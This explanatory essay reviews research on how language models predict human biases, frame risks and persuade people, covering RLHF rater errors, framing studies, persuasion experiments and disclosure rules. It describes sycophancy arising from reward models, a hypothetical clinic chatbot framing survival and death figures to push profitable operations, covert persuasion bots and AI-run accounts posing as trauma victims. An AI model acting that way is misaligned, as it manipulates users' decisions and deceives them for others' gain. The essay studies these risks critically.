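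Raters' beliefs about the system also affect their judgements. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the cliff road, but a car trained on that preference may fall off if it drives worse than she thinks. In the paper's human study, changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed their preferences. The usual model would treat this as a change in what people want.

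Errors like these may have given commercial assistants a wrong picture of human preferences, but this is still an inference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically how raters who favour answers that agree with the user can train a reward model to reward agreement itself. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters' working conditions also distort their ratings, but calls this only "plausible and testable".

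The insurance example requires a further inference, because the reward model in RLHF scores answers and doesn't estimate what a breakdown costs a particular user. An assistant that guesses this cost from a purchase relies on its implicit model of choice, which may not follow the logit rule or any other formula. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the models of 2024, if they reasoned first, would have tended to assume that people choose by expected value, but the study did not connect predictions about gambles to advice.

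Researchers could test the connection by telling an assistant about the $20 policy, asking what a breakdown probably costs the owner, and then asking whether she should pay the mechanic $150. An assistant that says $400 and recommends paying would be making the error the theory predicts. One that says $200 and still recommends paying would be making a different error.

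## Advice, framing and persuasion in conversation

A language model's assumptions about how people choose can affect both what it advises and how it words the advice. An assistant that misjudges why someone bought insurance may recommend the wrong fix. Even a correct recommendation can fail if the listener misreads it. Models can predict some biases in conversation, but they often exaggerate them and are poor at predicting what a particular person will choose. Models are also very persuasive in experiments, and this seems to come mostly from supplying many facts quickly, not from accurately predicting how people decide.

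### Misread advice and exploited biases

Suppose a drug cuts a patient's risk of a heart attack from 40% to 39% but adds a 0.1% risk of an equally serious stroke. The benefit is ten times the harm. An assistant that assumes people weigh risks by their probabilities could state these figures and expect the patient to take the drug.

However, with the decision weights Tversky and Kahneman estimated for losses, the drop from 40% to 39% counts as only about 0.63 percentage points, while the new 0.1% risk counts as about 0.84. A patient who weighs the two risks separately would refuse the drug, although everything the assistant told her was true. An assistant that predicted this could add the risks and tell her that her chance of a serious event falls from 40% to 39.1%. The weights come from gambles over money, so patients may react more or less strongly.

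The same knowledge could help someone who wants the patient to choose badly. If 90% of patients survive an operation and 92% survive on medication, a clinic that profits from operations could have its chatbot say that 90% of patients survive the operation, while 8% of those on medication die. Both figures are correct, but the wording makes the worse treatment sound better.

Making models better at predicting human error would therefore reduce the risk of misread advice but increase the risk of exploitation. The size of both effects depends on how well models already predict biases and on whether influencing people requires such predictions.

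### Predicting biases during a conversation

Pilli and Nallur tested people and models in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. Each of 1,648 people talked to a chatbot, which eventually asked them to choose between two options. Each participant saw one of six such problems.

Three problems concerned framing. In one, 100 people are stranded in a tunnel, and the participant chooses between saving 25 for sure and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Some participants read how many people each plan would save, and others read how many would die. Another gave the distance to two restaurants in either miles or minutes. In the third, people chose between a car and public transport, with or without a note about carbon emissions. Because the note adds information, this problem isn't a strict test of framing. The other three problems tested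 status quo bias by describing one option as the existing budget, investment or college job.

Before the choice, the researchers varied how hard participants had to think. Some answered simple questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others compared four musicians, each described by reference to earlier ones, and had to remember the details of the last one. Participants found this more complex dialogue much more mentally demanding.

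The models then received each participant's background and conversation, and answered in that person's place. The table shows results for GPT-4.1, which Pilli and Nallur consider the best of the seven models they tested. The size of each bias is given as Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages. The gap between 45% and 55% is an h of about 0.2, and the gap between 32% and 68% is an h of about 0.73.

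| Problem | People, simple dialogue | People, complex dialogue | GPT-4.1, simple | GPT-4.1, complex | Individual choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel rescue | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 | 60% |
| Restaurants | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 48% |
| Car or public transport | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 | 63% |
| Safety budget | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 72% |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 76% |
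| College job | 0.46 | 0.58 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 53% |

The complex dialogue made people considerably more biased in the tunnel and transport problems but had no clear effect on the other four. GPT-4.1 correctly indicated whether people showed a statistically significant bias in nine of the 12 combinations of problem and dialogue. GPT-4.1-mini was right on ten but was worse at predicting the effect of mental load. GPT-5, a newer reasoning model, was right on only four with the same minimal instructions.

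These counts don't measure the size of the bias, which GPT-4.1 often exaggerated. An h of 2.78 is about the gap between 1% and 99%, so GPT-4.1 predicted that nearly everyone would keep whichever college job they had. The settings probably contributed, because the researchers had each model give its most likely answer every time, which inflates majorities. Telling GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to biases didn't help, because it then showed a significant bias in 11 of the 12 combinations, compared with six for people.

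Predictions of individuals' choices were only modestly accurate, given that guessing would be right half the time. In the investment problem, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 28% when it saw only the problem to 76% when it also saw the participant's background and conversation. This may be because the model, given only the problem, chose for itself instead of predicting the participant's choice. It might then have picked the riskier investment, which most people did not, because its average return is 28%, compared with 9% for the safer one.

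However, GPT-4.1 doesn't seem to have learned much about individual participants, because its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced the participants' replies with random text. Pilli and Nallur warn that a model could use a conversation to find out who is susceptible to a bias and then exploit it. Their results suggest that GPT-4.1 could recognise situations in which people tend to be biased, but couldn't identify which people would be biased.

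The evidence on mental load is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Across the six problems, GPT-4.1's predicted changes in bias correlated with the actual changes at 0.60 to 0.77, depending on the instructions, but none of these correlations was statistically significant. GPT-5's correlation was −0.77 with the minimal instructions, so it tended to get the direction wrong.

### Separating wording from information

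A bad decision after reading a model's advice could result from wrong information or from the way the model presented it. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, try to separate the two. They compare three average payoffs:

- **R₀** is what a rational person would get without the model's information.
- **R\*** is what a rational person would get with it.
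- **R** is what the actual person gets after reading the model's message.

The information could be worth at most R\* − R₀. Rhetorical misalignment occurs when R is lower than R\*, and the loss is R\* − R.

For example, a doctor is considering a treatment that gains 10 points if it works and loses 15 if it fails. It works for half of all patients, so without further information she shouldn't use it, and R₀ is 0. A model can tell patients with a 70% chance of success from an equal number with a 30% chance. Treating a patient in the first group gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5 points on average. If the doctor treats everyone in that group and nobody else, the average over all patients, R\*, is 1.25. If alarming wording about failures makes her withhold the treatment from a fifth of the group, R falls to 1.00, and a fifth of the information's value is lost.

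The formula counts every shortfall from rational choice as an effect of the wording, including mistakes the doctor would have made with any wording. Comparing two messages that contain the same information is therefore a better test, though it is easy to choose messages that aren't equivalent. Cheng and colleagues give "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two descriptions of the same data, but a patient can improve and also have side effects. An accurate restatement of the first message would be "30% of patients don't improve."

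In the main experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. After answering each question, they read an analysis by one of eight models and could then change their answer. Across 939 trials, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, so the analyses helped overall. But on average across the models, participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of trials. The rate was 2.4% for GPT-5.1, zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.6% for a small version of Llama.

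In one case, a patient had earwax but no trouble hearing. The participant first gave the correct answer, then abandoned it after the model mentioned that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as loss aversion, because the model drew attention to a possible harm.

Participants' explanations most often showed deference to the model as an authority (58.9% of the cases the researchers could classify). This deference was often sensible, though Cheng and colleagues call it a bias, because GPT-5.1 answered 86.7% of its questions correctly, nearly twice the participants' initial rate.

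The experiment can't show that wording caused the harmful changes, because the models' analyses differed in content as well as style. Among participants who started with the correct answer, 10.3% switched to a wrong one after reading an analysis with a wrong conclusion, and 5.6% did so after reading one with the right conclusion. The switches after a right conclusion are better evidence of a problem with presentation, although some people might have changed their answers anyway when they reconsidered the question.

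Cheng and colleagues used simulated doctors to isolate the effect of wording. Each of the eight models wrote an analysis from the same list of neutral medical claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 then played both doctors who read it, one instructed to reason rationally and the other to show common biases. The two doctors disagreed on 1.1% of questions after reading GPT-5.1's analyses and on 14.6% after reading Llama-3.1-8B's. With Llama's analyses, the rational doctor was right 80.1% of the time and the biased one 74.0%.

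Cheng and colleagues conclude that wording alone can lead to worse decisions, especially with smaller models. But if all the analyses had contained the same information, a rational reader should have done equally well with each, and the simulated rational doctor's accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6%. Either the weaker models lost or distorted some of the claims, or the rational doctor was not very rational. A separate check with deliberately biased wording supports the second explanation, because the rational doctor showed the targeted bias in 69–86% of cases, compared with 92–94% for the simulated biased doctor. It is therefore still unclear whether models' wording harms real clinicians' decisions.

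### Models against expert persuaders

If understanding human bias gives an AI system unusual influence, that influence should be visible when it competes with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their conversation partner was human. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

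| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal (points) |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI models | About 13 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Randomly selected people | 4.7 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

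In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to similar lengths and delays, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

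When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in such studies agree to have somebody argue with them, but ordinary users usually want help with something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive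 conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

The result is reassuring about this kind of covert influence, but it doesn't show that hidden persuasion always fails. Users may seldom have raised the policy, giving the chatbot few chances to argue. By contrast, a patient who asks a clinic's chatbot to compare two treatments has raised the subject herself and is about to make a decision. The chatbot's wording then could matter more than eight weeks of occasional political remarks.

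Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared outside research settings. People have nevertheless tried to use AI to persuade others in real conversations. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a discontinued experiment in which 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in online discussions over four months. The accounts adopted false identities, including those of people who had suffered trauma, and tailored replies to each user's inferred age, gender, ethnicity and politics. This was clearly manipulative, whether or not the tailoring made the comments more effective.

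### Whether persuasion requires a model of choice

Tailoring a message to its listener may add little to its persuasive effect. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion and found that all four changed attitudes, but neither targeting a message to the individual nor letting people interact with the AI had much more effect than one generic message. If a persuader can do nearly as well with the same message for everyone, they don't need a detailed account of how each listener decides.

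Facts seem to matter much more. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but the effect dropped sharply when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

People may also resist an AI's arguments less than a person's. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. This effect does not require the AI to model human bias. It may not be general, because earlier research on conspiracy beliefs found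 that conversations were similarly persuasive whether people thought their partner was an AI or a human.

None of this proves that the models understand people poorly. They were as persuasive as elite debaters at the same speed and length, which probably takes some understanding of an audience. Supplying many claims may also exploit a mental shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. Participants in their experiments were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

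Changing someone's opinion also differs from exploiting a bias in a particular choice. The clinic's chatbot can influence the patient's choice by describing one treatment in terms of how many patients survive and the other in terms of how many die, without convincing her of anything false or arguing with her. A company could find that wording by testing thousands of versions and keeping whichever sold the most operations, without knowing why it worked. An accurate model of human choice would speed up the search but isn't necessary.

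### Making assistants better at predicting human error

The best argument for improving these predictions is that an assistant can't avoid influencing people. It has to put one option first and describe each risk somehow, and Pilli and Nallur point out that even a random presentation has an effect. They propose assistants that recognise when a user is especially likely to be biased, such as after a long and demanding conversation, and then set out the options more clearly.

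Keeping models ignorant of framing effects would also give limited protection. Psychology textbooks cover these effects, and the persuasion experiments suggest that a model can strongly influence people in other ways.

However, a seller can use the same predictions to choose the most profitable wording for each customer. This would be hard to notice, because every sentence could be true and no customer would see what the others had read. Better predictions of individuals would make such targeting more precise than GPT-4.1's.

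Well-meaning assistants could also cause harm. If a model exaggerates human biases, as GPT-4.1 did, it may try to correct a mistake the user was never going to make. For example, it might play down a small risk of stroke to a patient who has good reason to fear one because her mother had one. An assistant that chooses wording to lead people to the option it considers best is also making the decision for them, even if it has judged their interests correctly.

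Better prediction is easiest to justify when the assistant uses it to make information clearer in a way the user can see. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. Adding up a drug's risks gives the patient something to inspect, while switching between survival and mortality figures hides the comparison she needs, even if every statement is true.

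### Safeguards

As a simple precaution, an assistant can state a risk both ways, for example that 90 of 100 patients survive the operation and 10 die, and use the same format for every treatment. It then doesn't have to predict which wording would mislead a particular patient.

Developers can also restrict models to accurate claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories, but they were much worse at promoting them when instructed to provide only accurate information. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. An accuracy rule would not stop the clinic's chatbot, because its figures are all correct.

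Disclosure could help there, depending on what the company has to disclose. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of label on 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy with a persuasive chatbot:

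| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the AI | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

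Simply warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may not be enough. In *Just the Facts*, such a warning did not detectably weaken the AI's effect on conspiracy beliefs, and the analysis gave at least a 97% probability that the AI kept half or more of its influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr studied a different topic and used a different disclosure. They showed people the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to conceal its goal, but their experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of the rest. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) showed general warnings to randomly chosen participants before they talked with a persuasive AI, and its results offer some support for such warnings.

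Disclosure also relies on companies to report their aims honestly, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could test the clinic's chatbot by keeping the survival figures the same and changing which treatment earns the clinic more. If the chatbot switched to describing the operation by its deaths and the medication by its survivors, its wording would depend on the clinic's profits.
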